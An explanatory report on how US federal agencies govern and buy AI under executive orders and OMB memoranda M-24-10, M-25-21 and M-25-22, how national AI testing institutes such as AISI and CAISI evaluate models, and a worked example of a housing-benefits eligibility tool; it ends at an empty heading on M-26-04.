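# How US government agencies adopt AI, and how national AI safety institutes are staffed and funded

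## Two government roles: using AI and testing it

The United States government uses artificial intelligence (AI) and, separately, tests it. Departments and agencies buy, build and use AI systems for their own work, under rules set since 2020 by Congress, the president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management). A centre inside the Commerce Department tests private companies' most advanced models to find out what they can do and how well their safeguards work. The United Kingdom and several other countries have similar testing bodies. Such bodies are usually called "AI safety institutes", though the American and British ones have dropped "safety" from their names.

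Agencies' own uses of AI range from routine office work to medicine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 1,110 reported uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, rose from 32 to 282. About 61% of these generative uses were internal support work such as drafting and summarising. But the Department of Veterans Affairs had also started to automate parts of medical imaging, and the health department was extracting information from publications to spot polio outbreaks in places it had thought free of the disease. A veteran whose scan goes through such a system didn't choose it and probably can't opt out, which is a large part of why agencies have special rules for AI.

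### Orders, statutes and memoranda

Those rules come as statutes, executive orders and OMB memoranda, and the practical difference between them is who can undo them.

Congress passes a statute, normally with the president's signature, and it binds agencies until it expires or Congress amends or repeals it. The president can't cancel it. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes an executive order as a written directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. The order has to rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and it can't override a statute. The next president can revoke it quickly. Orders also usually end with a clause that denies outsiders any right to enforce them in court, so enforcement is mostly up to the White House.

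An OMB memorandum ranks below statutes and executive orders. OMB's director signs it to fill in details they leave open, such as definitions, deadlines and which official must approve what. Agencies must follow it, but OMB can replace it at any time, within the limits set by statutes and orders. Most of an agency's day-to-day requirements for AI are in these memoranda.

The main steps so far:

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Content | What happened next |
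|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Order | Common principles for agencies' AI; a list of each agency's uses | Congress put the list into law in 2022 |
| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | Statute | OMB guidance on agencies' AI; public compliance plans | Plans fall due every two years until 2036 |
| December 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Statute | Agencies must keep, share and publish inventories of AI uses | The duty outlasted the change of president in 2025 |
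| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Order | Government-wide approach to safe AI; a chief AI officer in each agency | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| March 2024 | M-24-10 | OMB memorandum | Detailed duties under both Acts and Order 14110 | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Order | New AI policy | Led to new OMB memoranda |
| April 2025 | M-25-21 | OMB memorandum | Current rules on how agencies govern and use AI | Governs agencies' AI today |

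The use case inventory, an agency's yearly list of its AI uses, began with Executive Order 13960, which Donald Trump issued in his first term. The order required agencies to list their unclassified and nonsensitive uses. Two years later, Congress required the inventory by statute in the Advancing American AI Act, so it was not at risk when Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 in his second term.

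The chief AI officer, the official responsible for AI governance in each agency, had a weaker legal basis. Biden required the post across the government in Order 14110, and *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the memorandum better known as M-24-10, set out its duties and seniority. Once the order ended, the post depended on OMB, which kept it in M-25-21 but could have dropped it without asking Congress. The order had also directed the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results from developers of the most powerful models, a directive that ended with the order.

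Even with a statute in place, the substance of federal AI policy can change with each administration, because Congress has mostly made the paperwork requirements durable. In the AI in Government Act, Congress called for OMB guidance at the end of 2020, and OMB issued M-24-10 more than three years later. The Act also leaves most of the content to OMB. As Young applied it, each agency must publish a plan for complying with the memorandum, then a new one after every update and every two years until 2036. Agencies could meet that requirement whether the memorandum was strict or lax.

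M-24-10 also had large exemptions. It did not apply to AI inside national security systems, and the Defense Department and intelligence agencies had to report only aggregate figures on uses within the memorandum's scope, rather than inventory each use.

### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model can break into computers. Its staff build 100 small practice systems, plant a security flaw in each, and hide a string of characters behind it. They connect the model to the tools a human hacker would use and let it work on each system for a fixed time. A script checks whether the model has produced the string. Suppose the model succeeds on 35 of the 100 systems.

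The 35% figure is a rough estimate. With 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or just under 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is about 9 points either way. Halving that margin would take 400 tasks, which means building 300 more.

The score also depends on which version of the model the testers had. Developers train their models to refuse many hacking requests, and a refusal counts as a failure here even if the model could have done the job. Testers therefore want a version with the safeguards off when they measure ability, and the version customers get when they measure the safeguards. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, only the developer can supply the unguarded version or give anyone access before release. This is why access comes up so often in these institutes' work. In summer 2026, for example, OpenAI limited the first preview of its model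 GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners". Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that it did so at the US government's request, to allow time for assessments of what the model could do. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

Open-weight models are easier to access because anyone can download and run them. The US centre evaluated one, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre. But unless the developer shares the files early, the centre can test a model only after release, when downloaded copies can't be recalled.

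The computing power an institute can afford partly determines what its tests find. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of cracking a particular system on any one try, and the tries are independent. Over 20 tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An institute that can pay for only one try per system will report a success rate of about 5%, which badly understates the danger from a real attacker who can keep trying.

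Testing also needs people who know which hacking tasks would matter in the real world and can notice when a model has passed by a trick. Someone has to keep the questions secret, since a model trained on them will score well even if it lacks the skill being tested. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's attempt to address this problem, a service that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the service. Some tests need far more than an automated script. To measure "uplift", or how much better people do a task with the model than without it, testers may have to recruit volunteers, give only half of them the model, and have experts mark the work. For a biology task, this can require a laboratory and months of specialists' time.

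### The first institutes

Until late 2023 governments had little capacity to run tests like these and mostly relied on what developers told them. The British government had begun to change that earlier in the year by setting up a small expert team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Around the time of the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

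Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced the American institute the same week, while she was in Britain for the summit, and the Commerce Department placed it in NIST. Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, later said she had laid out a vision of AI that serves the public interest on that trip. Biden had signed the order on 30 October, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the day the summit opened.

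Several leading developers made a voluntary agreement at Bletchley that governments should help test new models before release. Neither the US nor the UK institute began with an act of Congress or Parliament, so the two governments could set them up quickly and rename or redirect them just as quickly, which both soon did. Japan, Singapore and Canada were among the countries that founded their own institutes within about a year.

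### One centre, three names

The British and American institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February and kept its initials, AISI. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American one would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), CAISI would stay within NIST and act as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems.

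The American centre's next name resulted from a dispute about vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in the executive branch. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the change applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes.

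The order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI, which Congress enacted in January 2021, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including software that predicts which machine in a post office will break down next. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a hypothetical intellect well beyond the best human minds.

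Trump could not change the statutes this way, so the Advancing American AI Act still uses the term "artificial intelligence" and agencies' duties under it have not changed. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that he gave his science adviser 60 days to send Congress wording for an updated definition. Congress may be reluctant to change the term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, told followers that Congress would not call AI "SI" except for models at or near actual superintelligence.

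Agencies have mostly complied, if unevenly. Giella found a State Department page announcing a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" that used "AI" four times further down. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title within a day of the order, but the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to handling AI risks, kept its old name on the same page. Anyone searching for federal AI policy now has to try both terms.

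As a result, the testing centre got a third name, which NIST now uses in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. PBS News was using that name by 8 November, in *AP sources* (2026). It is still the same centre within the same parent agency, and CAISI remains the most convenient name for it, whatever year is being discussed.

### Where the two roles meet

M-25-21 requires agencies to test an AI system before using it for decisions with serious consequences. Testing it well takes the same skills as the hacking test above. The agency needs realistic tasks that the model hasn't seen, enough runs to get a reliable result, and people who can tell a real success from a lucky one. Agency officials told GAO that technical resources and budget were among their difficulties with generative AI, and that they were using existing frameworks and guidance to write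 their own policies. An institute dedicated to testing is an obvious place for agencies to look for help.

CAISI can most easily share its methods with other agencies. In November 2026, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to request comments by 22 February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for uplift studies. An agency could adapt that kind of study to compare caseworkers who have an AI assistant with those who don't.

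Test results are harder to reuse. If CAISI finds that a model is good at hacking, an agency's security office should hear about it. But that finding does not help predict whether the same model will leave out a diagnosis when it summarises disability claims. Young's memorandum M-24-10 made roughly this distinction. It covered tests of AI for a particular agency application, but not the development of metrics, methods and standards for the public or for the government as a whole. CAISI's general work on test methods is of the kind it left out. The disability office would still have to test the model on its own claims, with people who know what a complete summary should contain.

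## What OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires of agencies

The duty to run that test comes from M-25-21, which OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed on 3 April 2025. The memorandum's full title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Much of it urges agencies to adopt AI faster, buy American products and cut paperwork. The strictest safeguards apply only to uses that the agency itself classes as high-impact.

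OMB doesn't appear to have changed M-25-21 since issuing it. OMB's list of memoranda, as of 9 July 2026, shows no amendment or replacement. The only later memorandum listed with AI in its title is M-26-04, from December 2025, on "unbiased AI principles". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies how to apply M-25-21 to recruitment. M-25-21 takes precedence wherever it differs from that guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026).

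### Which agencies and systems it covers

M-25-21 applies to almost the whole executive branch, including the military departments, government corporations and the Executive Office of the President. It also binds independent regulatory agencies, which Trump's 2020 executive order on AI inventories had left out. The statutory definition of "agency" that OMB uses excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of Washington DC and the US territories, and government-owned, contractor-run laboratories.

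Some duties apply only to "CFO Act agencies", the 24 major departments and agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act. The Defense Department must follow the rules for high-impact AI, while OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow them but doesn't require it.

OMB interprets "AI" broadly. Any system that learns from data can count, however simple it is and however closely people supervise it, but software that only follows rules written by people does not. The requirements therefore cover a small statistical model that learned from old fraud cases but not a huge program of hand-written eligibility rules. They apply only to the AI function of a computer system.

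Four activities fall outside the memorandum altogether:

- regulating other people's use of AI
- examining a company's AI because the company is a target of enforcement
- developing measurement methods and standards for general use
- research that isn't meant to produce an application for the agency

The enforcement exclusion in M-25-21 is narrow. An agency does not have to apply the memorandum to a lender's algorithm that it is investigating, but it would have to if it used the same algorithm to investigate someone else.

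Like M-24-10, M-25-21 does not cover AI inside national security systems. In *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a June 2026 directive told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

### Duties in order of deadline

OMB set most deadlines as a number of days from 3 April 2025, which gives these dates:

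| Deadline | Duty | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 (60 days) | Keep or name a chief AI officer | Every agency |
| 2 July 2025 (90 days) | Convene an AI governance board | CFO Act agencies |
| 30 September 2025 (180 days) | Publish a compliance plan, then a new one every two years until 2036 | Every agency |
| 30 September 2025 (180 days) | Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies |
| 29 December 2025 (270 days) | Write a generative AI policy; update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | Every agency |
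| 3 April 2026 (365 days) | Document the minimum practices for every high-impact use | Every agency outside the intelligence community |
| Every year | Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every agency except Defense and the intelligence community |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) puts the last of the one-off deadlines at 15 April 2026. That count starts from the wrong day, because the signed memorandum is dated 3 April 2025.

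In a CFO Act agency, the chief AI officer must be a senior executive. In other agencies, the minimum is grade 14 on the General Schedule, one grade lower than M-24-10 required. An agency can give the role to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant AI expertise. The officer maintains the inventory of AI uses, sets up the process for classifying them, tracks the high-impact ones and arranges for independent review.

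The officer who decides when a safeguard can be waived is also supposed to promote AI, and their success depends on its adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes officers in the redefined role as "change agents and AI advocates". M-24-10 had also combined promotion with risk management, so the conflict between the two isn't new, but M-25-21 puts more emphasis on promotion.

The deputy secretary, or someone of equal rank, chairs the governance board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Other members come from offices such as budget, legal, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights. OMB now sets no minimum number of meetings, whereas M-24-10 required the full board to meet at least twice a year.

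An agency that doesn't use covered AI and doesn't expect to can publish a written statement saying so instead of a compliance plan. *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) set out the National Archives' plan twelve days before the deadline. The AI strategy, which is about expanding AI use, lists the uses that matter most to the agency's work, assesses how ready the agency is to adopt more, and covers plans for data, infrastructure, staff and investment.

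The generative AI policy must set terms of acceptable use and establish safeguards. In the main text, OMB writes only that agencies "should develop" the policy, but it includes the policy in the closing table of required actions. OMB issued a separate memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, the same day.

### What makes a use high-impact

OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

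- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

An agency therefore has to determine whether a decision has one of these effects and whether the AI's output is a principal basis for it. The effect is usually easy to establish. OMB doesn't define "principal basis", although the wording "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have more than one.

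OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several involve physical danger: controlling critical infrastructure, moving robots and vehicles, using force, handling hazardous chemicals or biological agents, and designing equipment that could hurt people if it failed. The health category includes diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance. Law enforcement uses include suspect identification, crime forecasting, face matching, social media monitoring and decisions on bail or parole. A separate category covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country.

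Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact when agencies use it for federal hiring, pay or dismissal, or to limit protected speech. Translation is on the list when the responses are legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision. The benefits category covers applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. The list also includes access to government buildings, sanctions and trade controls, and biometric identification of individuals in a crowd.

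An agency can rebut the presumption. An official who concludes that a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow. The memorandum is less clear about when agencies must report these determinations to OMB. The main text says chief AI officers submit them on request, while the closing table says agencies report them every year.

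OMB states that a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result. OPM's hiring guidance, written in consultation with OMB, is the most detailed official attempt to explain when AI output is a principal basis. In OPM's view, it generally isn't when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision.

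OPM treats résumé screening, for example, as presumptively high-impact. The AI might find and summarise the passages relevant to each job requirement, with references to the original documents. OPM would typically not class this use as high-impact if an official then reads the application and decides on that evidence. But if officials in practice just approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact whatever the formal procedure. OPM applies similar reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates.

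### The seven minimum practices

Every high-impact use needs all seven practices unless an exemption applies. For each one, the agency has to produce something:

1. For testing before deployment, it needs results that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan for reducing the risks. If a vendor keeps its code and model private, the agency must test from outside. It can query the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.
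2. The impact assessment is a written document, which the agency completes before deployment. It must cover the purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process; the quality of the data and the model's suitability; possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; a schedule for reassessment; and costs and savings. Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
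3. Monitoring requires continued testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to catch a decline in performance, legal problems or a change in how people use the system. The agency also has to fix what it finds.
4. Operators need training specific to the system, repeated periodically, so that they can interpret its output and manage the risks. The agency must assess them too.
5. Human oversight has to suit the use, with someone accountable. Where practicable, there must also be a fail-safe that limits serious harm. A safety mechanism that has to act instantly need not wait for a person's approval.
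6. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency can extend an appeals process it already has.
7. Users and the public need a way to give feedback, where appropriate, and the agency must use it in its decisions about the AI. A form with an open-ended question could be enough.

OMB sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of test cases or fixed interval between reviews. An agency could document that a tool is wrong one time in ten, and an official could accept that risk. OMB does require a plan to suspend a high-impact system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate.

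### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must track that certification centrally and still apply the minimum practices where practicable. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. OMB gives no figure for "limited", which leaves a wide range of unclear cases between a three-month pilot in one field office, which would plainly qualify, and a two-year pilot across half the country, which would be hard to defend.

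A waiver lets a system operate without one or more of the practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must decide in writing, after a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency publishes a summary as far as law and policy allow.

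Commentators have overstated how much of this is new. Young's memorandum, M-24-10, already included the "unacceptable impediment" ground for waivers, in the same words. Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), a comparison for the Federation of American Scientists, nevertheless describes that ground as more permissive than the Biden-era standard. M-24-10 also required public disclosure of waivers, which Brookings presents as an addition. The exemption for pilots is new, since M-24-10 had encouraged pilots only as a final stage of testing.

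Langevin's point about uneven capacity is better supported. In its compliance plan, the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small justice agency with few resources, expected no waivers and was still developing its policy for granting them. The Department of Homeland Security had a defined waiver process with yearly re-evaluation. Agencies' freedom to design their own procedures is much more useful to those with specialists on staff.

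If a high-impact use doesn't comply and has no exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. Under M-24-10, an agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, but M-25-21 has no such provision. M-25-21 sets no penalty for non-compliance, and OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system would have to sue under some other law. In practice, enforcement depends on the agency's own officials and OMB.

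### A benefits tool, from classification to appeal

Suppose an agency pays a monthly housing allowance to 200,000 households and checks once a year that each still qualifies. It buys a tool that reads pay slips and bank statements, compares income with the limit, and marks each household "eligible" or "not eligible" with a short reason. A caseworker approves every result before the agency acts on it.

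Continued eligibility for benefits is on OMB's list, and losing a housing allowance is a material effect, so the use is high-impact if the tool's output is a principal basis for the decision. The agency checks its activity logs and finds that caseworkers opened the underlying documents in only 15% of the cases marked "not eligible". In the rest, they approved what was on the screen. The tool's output is therefore a principal basis for those decisions, and the use is high-impact.

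If caseworkers instead read the documents every time, worked out the income themselves and recorded their reasons, an official could use OPM's argument to tell the chief AI officer that the use is not high-impact. OPM wrote its guidance for hiring, but the same reasoning applies here. The same software can therefore be high-impact or not, depending on how caseworkers use it in practice.

The agency tests the tool on 2,000 past cases in which two experienced caseworkers agreed on the answer. In 1,600 of them, the household qualified. The tool wrongly marks 48 of these households "not eligible", an error rate of 3%. If 160,000 of the agency's households qualify, the tool would wrongly flag about 4,800 a year. With 1,600 test cases, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the true number could plausibly be between 3,500 and 6,100.

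Half of the 48 errors occur among the 200 households with irregular pay, such as seasonal workers. Their error rate is 12%, compared with 1.7% for the other 1,400 households. The agency decides to send irregular-pay cases straight to caseworkers, without the tool's result. If the test sample is typical, the tool will then produce about 2,400 wrong flags a year.

The impact assessment has to compare the tool with the existing process. If caseworkers without the tool wrongly reject 2% of eligible households, or 3,200 a year, the tool as delivered would be faster but would wrongly reject more. Leaving the irregular-pay cases to caseworkers might bring the total down to about 2,800, if their 2% error rate holds for those cases too. It may not, because those cases are harder. The assessment should include that doubt, along with the costs, the privacy risks of reading bank statements and a date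 for retesting. An independent reviewer comments on the assessment, and the official sees the comments before signing.

For oversight, the agency requires a caseworker to open the documents and enter an income figure before ending any payment. If the tool breaks down, payments continue. Staff practise on cases that the tool got wrong, and each month a reviewer rechecks a random sample of its results. The agency repeats the test when the vendor installs a new version of the model, because the old results may no longer apply.

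A household that loses its allowance can ask for a person to review the decision and can use the agency's normal appeals process. The letter should include the income figure the agency used and its source, because the household would otherwise have little to contest. M-25-21 doesn't require the letter to mention AI.

Suppose the agency had started using the tool in 2024 and still had no impact assessment on 3 April 2026. It would have to turn off the eligibility verdicts unless the chief AI officer had granted a valid waiver, and being late isn't a ground for one. The document scanner and case-management system could keep running, since the duty to stop covers only the AI function.

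### What changed from M-24-10

Small differences in wording between two memoranda can decide whether anyone tests a system like this. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, observe that people seldom recognise such intermediate instruments as important. (Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House.)

Young's memorandum had two categories. "Rights-impacting" AI affected a specific person's or organisation's rights, opportunities or access to services. "Safety-impacting" AI affected human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to follow a common set of minimum practices for both, and extra ones for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI and applies one set of practices to all of it. Its definition no longer lists the environment among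 the protected interests.

M-24-10 already used the narrower test, "principal basis", in both of its definitions. The broader phrase, AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, appeared in its lists of uses presumed to meet those definitions. Accounts of the merger sometimes overlook this and suggest that OMB replaced the broader test with the narrower one.

Even if caseworkers using the housing tool carefully read every document, the tool would still significantly influence their decisions, so M-24-10 would have presumed it to be rights-impacting. Only the chief AI officer could rebut that presumption, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, the presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis", so an official who thinks the tool doesn't meet that standard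 can argue that the presumption never applied. OPM still tells agencies to document such a conclusion, but a lower-ranking official can now reach it, and OMB no longer asks for a formal risk assessment first.

The list of uses presumed to be high-impact is also shorter. Brookings notes that it no longer includes election infrastructure, copying a person's likeness without consent, emotion detection, most uses in education, tenant screening, or recommendations about child custody and adoption. A use in one of these areas can still be high-impact under the general definition, but if an agency decides it isn't, the agency need not explain why in writing.

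M-25-21 dropped several specific protections for people affected by AI decisions. M-24-10 had required agencies to tell people when rights-impacting AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, and to let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable. Agencies also had to test whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. M-25-21 does not impose any of these as separate duties, but agencies must still consider civil rights in the impact assessment and monitor for legal violations. OMB also now extends appeals and feedback to safety uses.

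Brookings sees more continuity than change in M-25-21, and it is right about the administrative framework. The chief AI officers, boards, inventories, impact assessments and waivers all survived. But a household that wrongly loses its allowance has little contact with any of these. For that household, the biggest change is probably the loss of notice, since people rarely appeal against a mistake they can't detect.

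### The argument over "principal basis"

The government argues for a narrow test on the grounds that caution can also do harm. When OMB issued the memorandum, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed a "widening gap" in AI adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, later wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were being "overly cautious" and treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. A personnel officer who tries something new risks being accused of misuse, while other people benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average against a target of 80, and good applicants may take another job in the meantime.

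Focusing on high-impact systems has some merit. An agency that applies all seven practices to a tool for drafting job advertisements has less time to test the tool that scores applicants. A category that includes everything also doesn't help reviewers decide what to examine first. *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*, a briefing from the law firm Perkins Coie, says the focus on high-impact systems may make the rules easier for some agencies to implement, but warns that it could reduce visibility.

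In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomes OPM's clear instructions but objects that a tool can have a "really significant impact on an outcome" without being subject to the safeguards. Anex-Ries's "most striking example" is AI that assesses a candidate, writes a summary and makes a recommendation, which will quite likely affect who gets the job. According to FedScoop, agencies often used the same reasoning in their latest inventories, concluding that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision itself.

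OMB's definition of the risks of using AI, which comes later in M-25-21, gives this objection some support. It includes cases where the AI "merely informs" a decision and where the people involved don't know how much it influenced them. Those are the cases in which an official is most likely to sincerely believe that the judgement was their own.

OPM partly answers this question. It calls the test "functional, not formal", so an official's signature doesn't meet it if the official just repeated the AI's reasoning. Even for résumé screening that isn't high-impact, OPM wants agencies to check samples for accuracy, especially where a decision would eliminate an applicant. It also expects the official to be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone.

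To know whether officials really exercise independent judgement, an agency has to study how often they open the documents, how often they overrule the AI, and whether they catch errors planted on purpose. Testing and monitoring would provide that evidence, but M-25-21 requires them only after the agency has classed the use as high-impact. The housing agency would also have an incentive to reclassify its tool once it makes its caseworkers read the documents, because it could then drop the monitoring that would show whether they keep doing it.

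The critics seem right about tools that recommend or rank, because their influence is strong and hard for users to notice. Starr's case is stronger for drafting and search tools. OMB could keep the narrow test and still close most of the gap by requiring a small check of reviewers' behaviour before an official can declare a listed use not high-impact. Either side might also argue that the high-impact label is less of a burden than agencies fear. OPM tells them the label "is not a prohibition on adoption", and Anex-Ries makes the same point.

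In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman argues that the Biden administration tried to use the government's purchasing power to create demand for trustworthy AI, and that M-25-21 abandons this effort. If she is right, the effects go beyond federal agencies, because vendors will have less reason to develop the evidence that a careful buyer would request.

### When AI use creates a federal record

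Anyone who later wants to know what an official relied on will need the agency's records. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and activities, and allows them to destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives' acting chief records officer issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

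According to the National Archives, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. The material is more likely to be a record if staff rely on it for a decision, share it with colleagues or save it in an agency system for official business. An AI meeting summary that somebody circulates is probably a record, as is a log of queries that investigators capture and use. A log that one employee keeps only as a memory aid, and that nobody uses for a decision, is probably a personal file. The agency hasn't necessarily "received" text that merely remains on a company's servers, for instance in ChatGPT or Claude.

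If the housing tool's verdict were saved in the case file and used to end an allowance, it would very likely be a record. How long the agency would have to keep it is less certain. The National Archives lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records as soon as they have created the record that follows. If an agency classed the verdict as intermediary, it could delete the verdict once the caseworker's decision was on file, and nobody could then compare the two to see whether the caseworker had changed anything.

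## Rules for buying AI

The housing agency in the example bought its tool from a vendor. Outside companies supplied or helped build most of the AI that federal agencies have deployed, so an agency can do much of what M-25-21 calls for only if its contract allows it. It can't retest a tool after an update the vendor didn't disclose, or judge the quality of training data the vendor won't describe. If the agency didn't ask for update notices and information about the data before signing, it has to negotiate for them afterwards with a vendor that knows how expensive it would be to switch.

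### The general terms in M-25-22

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, set the basic rules for buying AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-18, but largely kept the earlier memorandum's goals, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology.

M-25-22 applies to contracts from invitations to bid issued on or after 30 September 2025. It also applies to an older contract once the agency uses an option to renew or extend it after that date. An older contract with no such option can run to its end without the new terms. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt.

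The memorandum also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To decide whether a product qualifies, an agency considers whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that corrects spelling would probably be exempt, unless the agency uses it mainly for its AI functions. The memorandum also does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as a consultant's chatbot, though agencies must consider whether to require contractors to disclose it.

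The contract must permanently bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on the agency's non-public inputs, or on the resulting outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents. For instance, the housing agency's vendor could not use 200,000 households' pay slips to improve a product it sells to banks without that consent. The vendor may collect and keep agency data only when the work reasonably requires it.

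Contracts must also state which intellectual property belongs to the government and which to the vendor, but OMB doesn't prescribe the split. The split matters most when a vendor has used an agency's data to adapt a model, because the agency may have paid for an improvement that it can't take elsewhere.

High switching costs are one form of what OMB calls "vendor lock-in". Suppose a housing agency pays $1.5 million a year for an AI tool and a competitor offers the same service for $1.1 million. If only the first vendor's software can read the agency's case notes, and converting them costs $1 million, the agency needs two and a half years to recover the cost of switching. If it can export the notes for $100,000, it needs three months. OMB memo M-25-22 calls for contract terms that make switching easier, such as portable data and models, knowledge transfer, rights to code produced under the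 contract, and transparent pricing.

The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must use test data that it has defined itself. OMB thinks the vendor should not be able to see this data, since it could then tune the tool to the test. The vendor may run the tests instead, but the agency must then watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough to reproduce.

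OMB is much less strict about updates. It encourages agencies to make vendors restore the previous version if a new one falls short, and tells them only to "consider" requiring notice of new features. This seems too lenient, since agencies need to retest after an update.

For high-impact uses, the contract must ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices, and the agency should tell bidders in advance what documentation it will need. A footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, but M-25-21's broader wording is "a principal basis". The footnote adopts M-25-21's definition, so the broader wording should prevail, but a purchasing officer who reads only M-25-22 might leave the safeguards out of a contract that needs them.

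### "Unbiased AI" in M-26-04

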